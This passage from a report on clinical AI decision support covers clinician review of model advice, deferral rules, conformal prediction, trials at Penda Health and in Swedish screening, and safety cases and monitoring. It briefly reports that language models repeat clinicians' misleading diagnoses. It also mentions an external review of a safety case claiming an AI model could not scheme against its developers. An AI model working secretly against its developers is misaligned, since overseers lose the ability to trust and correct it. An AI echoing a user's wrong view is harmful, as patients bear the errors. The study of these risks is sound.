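Some designs make clinicians record their own view before they see the advice, but the evidence that this improves decisions is weak. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who used it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its output. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who started with the AI did 8.9 percentage points better. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise found that physicians who used AI throughout did about as well as those who diagnosed first, and sometimes better.

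However, the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 87% alone, so following it usually helped. This makes the trial a poor test of what happens when the advice is wrong. When Schlicker and colleagues made their AI fail, participants who had answered before seeing its answer did worse than those who saw its answer first.

The hospital still has a good reason to record the first answer, because it can then count how often advice makes a decision worse. Among the physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in 12. Recording a first choice of vasopressor dose takes seconds, so it seems worth doing for a dosing tool, but it is harder to justify for every routine diagnosis.

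The model should not be shown the clinician's answer before producing its own, because a physician could easily mistake a repetition of their own view for independent agreement. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently, but noticed that its analysis seemed to draw on the physician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this with data from the trial. GPT-4o listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8.3% of simulations without the clinician's diagnoses as input, and in 79.4% with them.

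Lopez and colleagues also tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases, each given with a misleading opinion from a clinician that left out the true diagnosis. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure helped. A simpler precaution is to have the software run the model on the case alone, store the result and show it only after the clinician has answered.

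Human second opinions can lose their independence in the same way. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in that region. Running one model repeatedly is a different kind of second opinion. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. The models then repeated 5.3% of a clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. This method removes intermittent errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. For a dangerous dose, a senior colleague who can examine the patient is probably a better second opinion, if one is on duty.

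### Recommending, criticising or showing a risk

A tool can recommend a treatment, criticise the clinician's plan, or show a risk and leave the plan to the clinician. A recommendation is the quickest to use and the easiest to follow without thinking. It can also remind clinicians of what they have forgotten. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reading AI recommendations. Alone, they fell short mostly by leaving out tests, treatments and safety checks. They did not accept every recommendation, and one rejected advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. The study was very small, and the added tests and treatments would cost money.

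*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a prototype for sepsis in which the physician selects a plan and sees the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug. Showing only a risk seems to leave the doctor more freedom and may help them think through the options. But a doctor who tries several plans and picks the one with the lowest risk is in effect following a treatment recommender. The prototype then has the same weakness as the AI Clinician, because past records can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

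A tool that critiques a clinician's plan requires the clinician to think through a plan first. It can also save time by commenting only when it finds a problem, but the clinician may then mistake a lack of comments for approval.

### Warnings at Penda Health

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested such a tool on a large scale. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for likely errors. Officers had to press a button to get feedback from the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

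The second version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means it found moderate concerns, which the officer can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

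Penda had considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking too early produced warnings about things the officer had not yet typed. The team also had to relax the rules for incomplete histories, which triggered too many red alerts, and speed up the software until replies averaged under three seconds. The green tick was useful because without it officers waited in case a warning was coming.

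Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without the tool across almost 40,000 visits. Physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it, or one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. That works out to treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

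The raters found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green result for treatment, compared with 68.1% of those that ended in red. The colour was therefore informative, but an officer who took green to mean that the treatment had no errors would have been wrong in about a third of those visits.

At first, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Both rates were between 35% and 40% of visits. Penda then coached officers, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each officer how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Ranking officers this way is risky, because it rewards them for clearing alerts whether or not the advice is good.

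*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one or to detect rare harms. Reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

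Notes again contained more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Some of this improvement may reflect better record-keeping more than better care, since the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%. The main problem seems to have been that officers neglected good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. One reason may be that the trial used none of the extra incentives from the earlier study. Newer models would probably write better alerts, but that alone would not make officers act on them.

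Averages can hide individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

### One clinic's time budget

A hospital or clinic can estimate before launch whether staff will have time for the review. During Korom and colleagues' study, an average Penda clinic had about 44 eligible visits a day. At the later trial's median of 11 minutes each, these visits would take about eight hours of officers' time.

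Suppose 35% of visits start with a red alert, as they did by the end of the study, and officers change something in 77% of those, as they did in the trial. Suppose also that a senior clinician reviews the 20% of visits that still have a red alert and a random tenth of the rest. The senior review and the minutes per task are assumptions.

| Task | Visits a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
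| Officer reads the red alert | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Officer changes the notes or plan | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Senior clinician reviews visits left in red | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Senior clinician reviews a sample of the others | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | | | 116 |

The alerts would add 51 minutes to the officers' day, or just over a minute per patient. Officers would need about 15 more minutes for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of visits with a red alert. The senior clinician would need 65 minutes, compared with 220 to review every visit.

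In the trial, median consultation time was 11 minutes with and without the tool. Officers may have spent less time on alerts than this budget allows, or taken the time from something else, such as examining the patient. A clinic that adopts the tool should find out which.

### Choosing which cases a person must check

If clinicians don't have time to check every case, the software or the hospital needs a rule for choosing which ones they review. Some cases, such as a sudden change in vasopressor dose, should go to a clinician however confident the model is, because an error could be severe. For the rest, engineers can use deferral, in which the model withholds its output on some cases and passes them to a clinician.

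The simplest rule sends a case to a clinician when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. A sepsis model might handle patients with a predicted risk below 5% or above 80% and pass the others to a nurse. This rule fails when the model is confidently wrong. An older patient with sepsis may have no fever, and heart medicine may keep their pulse normal. If the model gives that patient a risk of 1%, nobody will check. The rule also depends on calibration. If patients with a predicted risk of 4% at a new hospital actually have a risk of 10%, 1,000 unchecked patients at that score will include 100 with sepsis instead of 40.

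Engineers can also check for unfamiliar inputs. The software measures how far a new patient's data are from the training data, for example by comparing them with the most similar past patients, and refers the case to a clinician if the distance is greater than for 99% of a held-out group. This could catch a child's record in a tool built for adults, even if the model's confidence score is high. But it would miss an error on a patient whose data look ordinary, such as a patient whose record contains someone else's blood results. It can also miss a change in what the data mean. If doctors start ordering a lactate test for every admission, a test order no longer suggests that someone suspects sepsis, though each record looks much the same as before.

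#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, sized so that the sets contain the truth at a rate the hospital chooses. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three causes of acute breathing failure. The hospital takes nine past patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training. For each one, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. In order, the scores are:

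0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

With n past patients and a target rate of 1 − α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For nine past patients and a target of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.60. The set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

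| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Chronic lung disease | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Pneumonia |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | Empty |

The software could show the result for patient A and pass patients B and C to a doctor. The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, their score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the nine known scores. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the correct answer. This argument doesn't require understanding the model, so it is attractive for opaque models. A hospital would use hundreds of past patients, because a cutoff based on nine could be far off by chance.

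The chosen rate is an average over all patients, and it need not hold for the patients whose diagnoses nobody checks. Suppose a hospital sets the rate at 90% for 1,000 patients, of whom 600 get a single diagnosis and 400 get several. About 100 sets will omit the correct diagnosis. If the larger sets all include it, those 100 errors fall among the 600 single diagnoses, and about one in six of the unchecked diagnoses is wrong.

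The method can fail for an individual patient when the model is confident but wrong. A patient with a blood clot in the lung, which is not among the three options, could get a probability of 0.95 for pneumonia and a set containing only pneumonia. The guarantee itself no longer holds if the patient population changes. If 35% of patients at a new hospital had scores above 0.60, the sets would contain the correct diagnosis only 65% of the time, and staff might notice nothing unusual about them.

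#### Learned deferral

Unlike these rules, learned deferral takes into account whether the clinician would do better than the model. Engineers train the software on cases where they know the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. The software then refers a case to the clinician when the model's expected error exceeds the clinician's by enough to justify the clinician's time.

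Suppose a model misreads 30% of blurred scans and radiologists misread 35%. For scans taken after surgery, the model misreads 12% and radiologists 4%. An uncertainty threshold of 20% would send the blurred scans to radiologists, who read them slightly worse than the model, and leave the model with the post-surgical scans, which radiologists read much better. Learned deferral would send radiologists the post-surgical scans and leave the blurred ones to the model, though it may be best to retake a blurred scan.

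The rule learns from past records which cases to pass to a clinician. If those records contain no examples of a particular kind of confident mistake by the model, the rule can't have learned to pass those cases on. Changes in the patients or the clinicians can also make the rule less reliable. A rule trained on specialists' answers will send the wrong cases to new junior doctors, and even the specialists may make more errors if they now see only difficult scans all day.

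All four methods can therefore leave confident errors unchecked. A hospital can look for these errors by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the software did not pass on to a clinician. If reviewers check 500 such cases and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.6% by the rule of three, assuming the reviewers would have recognised an error.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

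The software in MASAI, Transpara, scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Of the 16 radiologists, only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks.

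Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to take advantage of the bias this would cause. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to call a healthy woman back, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. This is sensible if the scores are good, but if a woman with cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist who reads her images already expects to find nothing.

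In an interim analysis, the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. The 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7 contained six, so radiologists read about 5,000 of these examinations for each cancer they found.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that with AI, radiologists in the full trial made 61,248 readings for 53,043 women, and without it they made 109,692 readings for 52,872 women. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assumed, making 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

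In the latest results, from Gommers and colleagues, the rate of interval cancers (those found between screenings) was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range is within the trial's preset limit of a 20% increase, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), though the researchers reported this only descriptively. Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers, but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

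The results come from one reading centre, one type of mammography machine and one version of the software, so another screening programme should check the scores on its own images first.

Radiologists found few cancers in examinations with low scores, and a 2026 trial in Nature Medicine, summarised by cancer.fr, tested leaving such examinations unread. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but they called back 14.8% more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. Detection figures also cannot show how many cancers were present in the unread images. Establishing that takes years of follow-up, as it did in MASAI.

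### Whether the reviewer is only a token safeguard

Critics say that putting a human in the loop often serves to make a system look safe. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the "greenwashing" of polluting products, because it implies control without describing what the person does. They cite Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. European data protection law can also encourage this, because some rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can escape the corresponding duties by adding a person.

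Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, combining them tended to lower performance. This seriously challenges the assumption that a reviewer can only help. The combination may still beat unaided clinicians, as it did in the Everett trial, because the review compared it with the better of the two. The result is also an average over many tasks and designs, so it cannot show whether a particular clinician review process works.

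A hospital can specify oversight and test it like any other safety measure. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. They also distinguish three aims, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system alone. A hospital should claim only the aim it has tested. The MASAI trial, for example, is good evidence for a whole screening procedure, but it did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

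For a dosing tool, a safety requirement might be for doctors to stop at least 95% of a defined set of dangerous recommendations in a simulation with normal staffing and interruptions. The physicians in the Imperial simulation, who stopped 83%, would fail. The hospital could then add a hard limit on the dose, require a second signature or reduce the tool's authority, and test again. The hospital would also need a limit on how many safe recommendations doctors stop, since they could meet the first requirement by stopping every recommendation.

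Passing such a test does not prove that doctors will be as careful six months later on a night shift, when they know nobody is watching. Hospital records can help show whether they are. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations in a row, after two seconds on each, is probably not reviewing them. Individual doctors may also miss a pattern that is visible across many patients, so Gaube and colleagues recommend that other staff monitor the system as a whole. At Penda, managers noticed from the combined records that officers were leaving good warnings unresolved.

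## Assembling and judging the safety case

By this stage an assurance team has a hazard log, test results for the model and perhaps a simulation of the doctors' review. Someone who did none of this work, such as a hospital's medical director, then has to decide whether the tool is safe enough to use. The safety case should give that person an argument they can check.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry and spread to British railways, petrochemical plants and the armed forces, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a study of AI in ambulance services. The argument is usually based on risk, so the team must show that it has understood and dealt with the relevant risks. The alternative is to presume that a product is safe because its makers followed the technical standards, but a sepsis tool could meet every software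 standard and still recommend a dangerous dose.

### A fragment for a sepsis recommender

Suppose a hospital wants to use the redesigned dosing model from the study by Jia and colleagues. The tool would work at A1, so a doctor would write every order. The hospital decides to accept the tool only if it causes a sudden change in vasopressor dose in no more than 2 patients per 1,000.

The top claim is that limit, written as a true-or-false statement. The context defines its terms. Here the patients are adults with sepsis in this hospital's intensive-care unit, and a sudden change is a difference of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses. The strategy explains how the claim breaks down into sub-claims. The tool can cause the hazard only if the model recommends a sudden change and the doctor accepts it, so the argument has one branch for the model and one for the doctor's review. Evidence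 supports each sub-claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence, and a good case lists the known defeaters.

| | Model | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The model recommends a sudden change for no more than 3% of patients | Doctors stop at least 95% of these recommendations on a normal shift |
| Evidence | It did so for 8% of 2,160 test patients | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations in the Imperial simulation |
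| Known doubts | The test patients were American; a jump of 0.746 does not count as sudden | The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme; doctors had no time pressure and no other patients |

If both sub-claims were true, the tool would cause a sudden change in 3% × 5% of patients, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The evidence gives 8% × 17%, or about 14 per 1,000. Both figures assume one such recommendation per patient. The hospital should reject this case, even though a stopping rate of 83% might sound reassuring on its own.

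The developers could respond with a hard limit that blocks any recommended change above 0.75. They could test the limit completely, and the top claim would then no longer depend on the doctors. But a reviewer who had read the list of doubts would ask for a lower limit that also blocks the jump of 0.746.

### The six stages of AMLAS

For the model's branch, a team can follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York method that Festor and colleagues used for the AI Clinician. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a template argument that the team fills in with its own evidence. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

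1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet. It words them without reference to any machine-learning technique, for example "the tool shall not recommend a dangerous change of dose".
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable conditions on the model. Some concern performance, such as the 3% limit. Others concern robustness, such as keeping to that limit when a blood result is missing. Experts then check that a model meeting the conditions would in fact be safe.
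3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs and checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It prepares separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** The developers build and test candidate models, and record why they chose the type of model, its settings and its alert thresholds.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement, by testing, mathematical proof or both.
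6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the hospital's systems and tests it in realistic clinical scenarios. It also predicts the model's errors and designs the system to detect and tolerate them.

Hawkins and colleagues give medical examples of how much the data matter. To detect acute kidney failure, DeepMind trained a model on patient records that were 93.6% male. A requirement for balanced data should have ruled this out. In another project, a model for reading retinal scans made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A team using American records for a British tool should explain how differences in patients, policies and equipment affect the data. The AI Clinician's developers would have to explain this before a London hospital could rely on results from Boston.

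The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and should hide those cases from the developers. Otherwise the developers could fix the individual cases without fixing the weakness behind them. Engineers can also sometimes prove mathematically that small changes in the inputs never alter a model's output, but this means little to a doctor until someone defines "small" in clinical terms, such as the normal error of a blood pressure reading.

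AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which every training case comes with a correct answer, but sepsis records don't include a correct dose. Hawkins and colleagues think that reinforcement learning can still benefit from AMLAS, particularly from the stages on requirements and data. For a tool like the AI Clinician, the method can therefore support a claim that the model rarely recommends sudden changes, but it is much less useful for showing that the recommended treatment is good.

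*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. It counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces, which is a lot of documentation for one component.

### What AMLAS leaves to the wider system

The AMLAS argument rests on a written assumption that the team has correctly defined the safety requirements passed down to the model. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof of that assumption and the decision on how much risk is acceptable to the safety case for the whole system. If the hazard analysis missed the danger of sudden dose changes, a model could pass all six AMLAS stages and still recommend them.

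The doctor's review is also mostly part of the wider system, but it affects the model's requirements. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to account for human oversight, including automation bias, when setting them. A team that expects doctors to catch most errors can reasonably set less strict requirements for the model. In the sepsis example, the 3% limit is strict enough only if doctors stop 95% of sudden changes. If they stop 83%, a model that exactly meets its limit would cause about 5 sudden changes per 1,000 patients, more than twice what the hospital accepts.

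The NHS has published a supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. In it, the NHS asks manufacturers to analyse the whole care pathway before starting AMLAS, and to write safety requirements for human factors such as automation bias as well as for the technology. It also recommends involving clinicians in four of the six AMLAS stages, for example to judge whether the data suit the intended patients.

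The supplement warns that a high overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions. It also calls for a safety requirement on drift, although its table and text refer manufacturers to different parts of AMLAS. Historical records from the hospital that will use the tool may be biased, because past staff, equipment and procedures shaped them. The manufacturer and the hospital must agree who will monitor the tool and who will manage changes to it. If a manufacturer says it can do both without the hospital's help, the supplement advises asking for clear evidence. This guidance is sensible, but it sets no minimum standard for testing whether clinicians catch the tool's wrong advice.

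### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England's clinical safety standards require a safety case from the manufacturer, under DCB0129, and from each hospital or other care organisation that uses the product, under DCB0160. Every customer can use the manufacturer's case, but each must also write a case of its own covering local risks.

The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, this officer reviews the risks, ensures that the organisation manages them before the system goes live, and gives clinical sign-off. The main documents are the hazard log and the clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence. Senior management remains accountable for the systems it deploys.

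*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must give its report to the hospital, including any risk controls it expects the hospital to carry out. For an advisory sepsis tool, the doctor's check of each dose would probably be one of these controls. The manufacturer can write "a doctor reviews every recommendation" in its hazard log, but the hospital has to find out whether its own doctors, on its own rota, do this well enough. If it cannot show that they do, its safety officer has good reason to withhold sign-off.

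Shahidipour says that the standards apply to a software medical device that forms part of a health IT system, but not to one that stands alone or to software inside a physical device such as an insulin pump. They would therefore cover a dosing model that advises doctors through the electronic record, but not the same model built into a vasopressor pump. The pump's manufacturer would still follow the international device standard, ISO 14971, and disclose the remaining risks. It would not have to share its full risk file, however, so the hospital could have less information about the pump version even though that version has more authority.

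NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which wanted the standards to stay mandatory and named AI governance as a gap. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, it ran a public consultation that included questions on whether riskier products should face stricter requirements and whether the guidance should cover AI. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses before it revises the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply.

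The digital clinical safety standards have weaker legal force than people often suppose. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* describes compliance as required by law, but its more detailed consultation papers say that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law to allow standards that organisations "must comply" with and that also bind IT suppliers. The revised standards will probably use these powers.

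### How often organisations follow the standards

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England and received 204 replies. Their estimate that over 10,000 digital tools lack documented assurance is extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations identified. Only 17.3% of the tools with usable data had safety case reports under both standards.

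These figures cover digital tools of every kind, so they do not show how well NHS organisations assure machine-learning tools. Some of the missing reports may exist, but doctors and safety officers can't use a report that their organisation can't find. One respondent said that it did not ask for the manufacturer's report during procurement. Thirteen organisations reported that all their tools were fully assured, but none of these had more than 50 tools, while one trust in the survey had more than 1,100.

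A hospital may also know little about its own software. *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* quotes a trust that used qSOFA, a published three-item score, to detect possible sepsis but said that "the exact algorithm is not known". A hospital may not understand even a readable model if it has never asked how its supplier implemented it.

A tool with a report is not necessarily safe either. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases, but they mention some that organisations had copied from elsewhere or failed to update after the software changed. The standards do not define a good safety case or provide for audits. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

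### Signs of a weak case

A reader who lacks the time or expertise to check a whole safety case can still look for four common weaknesses.

- **The case counts human review as a control but gives no data on it.** A reader can set the share of errors that clinicians catch to zero and see whether the top claim survives. If it doesn't, the case needs a measured figure for this tool and for staff like those who will use it.
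- **The test patients differ from the ward's patients.** Age, severity of illness, the rate of the condition and the equipment all matter. Emory and Michigan, for example, needed very different alert thresholds for the same Epic model.
- **The evidence does not bear on the hazard.** A high AUROC for predicting sepsis does not show that alerts arrive in time to help. One check is to ask whether a worse result would have made the hazard look more likely.
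- **The case states no condition for withdrawing the tool.** A hospital could, for instance, commit to suspending the dosing tool if sudden changes exceed 3% of patients in any month. Without such a condition, staff may explain away each bad result as it comes.

Developers with far more resources than a hospital make similar mistakes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that an AI model lacked the ability to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers found a vague top claim, limited analysis of hazards and evidence that did not adequately support the argument. The tests showed how the model behaved in specific tasks, but the claim was about abilities it might have without showing them. A medical team leaves the same gap when it tests an opaque model in a few situations and claims that it is safe in all situations.

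### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013).

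The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took almost four years and more than £400,000 to produce. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Nimrod Review's verdict that the case "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for evidence to support that conclusion, which is confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave (2017) later blamed a culture of "paper safety", with cases that were long, obscure, outsourced to industry and written without enough input from the people who operated the equipment. The Nimrod Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

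A similar assumption has appeared in the NHS, where a council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that old systems which had run for years without problems probably carried less risk, Oskrochi and colleagues report. NHS England asked in a consultation whether such systems should face lighter requirements if they were "proven in-use". A long record is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed the harm. In one widely used GP records system, the heart disease risk calculator QRISK2 gave wrong results for seven years because the software misread patients' records. The error affected more than 260,000 people.

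The loss of the Nimrod aircraft is a better argument against bad safety cases than against safety cases in general. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, cites the finding that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. It adds that the actual case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel apart from sources of ignition. A hospital could make the same mistake by commissioning a safety case with hundreds of pages about a neural network when a hard limit on the dose would control the main hazard.

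It is unclear how much safety cases reduce harm. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that statistically meaningful data on their effects are hard to obtain. It also cites Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, who were optimistic about using safety cases for digital health, but only alongside "far-reaching structural changes".

### Doubts, numbers and outsiders

Teams can reduce confirmation bias by making the search for defeaters a formal part of their work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that they look for defeaters systematically and record how they answered each one, much as they record hazards in a hazard log. It also describes the counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false. For the sepsis tool, somebody would make the strongest possible argument that it will cause more sudden dose changes than the hospital accepts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides standard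 forms for recording defeaters, and its developers held workshops where military and outside experts looked for them. This takes little effort, but a team that wants its product approved may still record only the doubts it can answer.

Another remedy is to state how confident the team is in each claim. Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims and the team is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A case can therefore look strong at every step and still be weak overall, which is easy to miss in a long document. However, these confidence levels can be hard to justify. Test data can support a figure for how often the model recommends a sudden change, but no experiment measures the chance that the team overlooked a hazard. Inventing a figure would make the case look more rigorous than it is.

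Outside reviewers are probably the strongest safeguard, because they have less reason to want the tool approved. *Assurance 2.0* points out that they usually arrive late, when a design is expensive to change. The external review of DeepMind's case used counter-examples and counter-cases, and found that tests of the model's behaviour needed support from evidence about the developer's own processes and organisation. In the NHS, the first independent reader of a manufacturer's case is often the hospital's clinical safety officer, who may have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. Oskrochi and colleagues want better training for these officers and a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports. A hospital considering a sepsis tool could then read the case before buying it and learn from problems that other hospitals have found.

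## Monitoring the tool after launch

A safety case describes a tool, its patients and its users at the time of writing, and all of them change. The case for a sepsis model might rest on a sensitivity of 80%, measured in a silent trial. A year later, the hospital may have opened a cancer ward and replaced its blood analysers, so the figure may no longer hold even though the model has not changed. Drift is a change in patients, data or practice that alters how well a model performs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists sources of drift including new devices, new coding systems and changes in how common a disease is.

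Some drift is sudden. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, a normal result of 1 becomes about 9, which the model would treat as a sign of severe illness. Other drift takes years. For example, the 3% limit on sudden changes in vasopressor dose is based on past American treatment records. If doctors now start vasopressors earlier, the limit no longer reflects current practice.

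Clinicians' behaviour also changes as they use the tool. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 meeting, discusses software that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Clinicians can edit each summary and rate its quality. Participants doubted that this safeguard would stay reliable, because people may read less carefully as they get used to the software. The physicians in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but they were all using the system for the first time.

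### What to record

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends keeping enough information to reconstruct what happened, including the software version, the relevant inputs and outputs, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. The table shows one way to apply this recommendation to a sepsis tool.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
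|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing values | A faulty data feed or a change in the patients | A change in what a measurement means |
| Outputs and software version | A rise in alerts or in sudden dose changes | Whether the advice was right |
| Clinician's response and time taken | Staff losing trust, or approving without reading | The reason for each decision |
| Patient outcomes | Harm or benefit | Whether the tool caused it |
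| Incidents and near misses | Failures that nobody predicted | Anything that staff don't notice or report |

Changes in a tool's input data usually give the earliest warning of a problem. If a laboratory switched from reporting lactate in mmol/L to mg/dL, monitoring would show a ninefold rise in the average value within a day, whereas the tool's resulting errors might take weeks to confirm.

Overrides are harder to interpret. If doctors rejected 30% of recommendations in January and 10% in June, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. The workshop's participants suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer ratings, but cautioned that many other things affect clinicians' behavior. A hospital could get a clearer answer by asking a second doctor, who has not seen the first decision, to judge a random sample of accepted recommendations. It could also repeat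 the simulation it ran before launch.

The participants agreed that developers should choose these signals before deployment, not after an accident. A team that chooses them later can too easily settle on ones that make the tool look safe.

### How many cases an alarm needs

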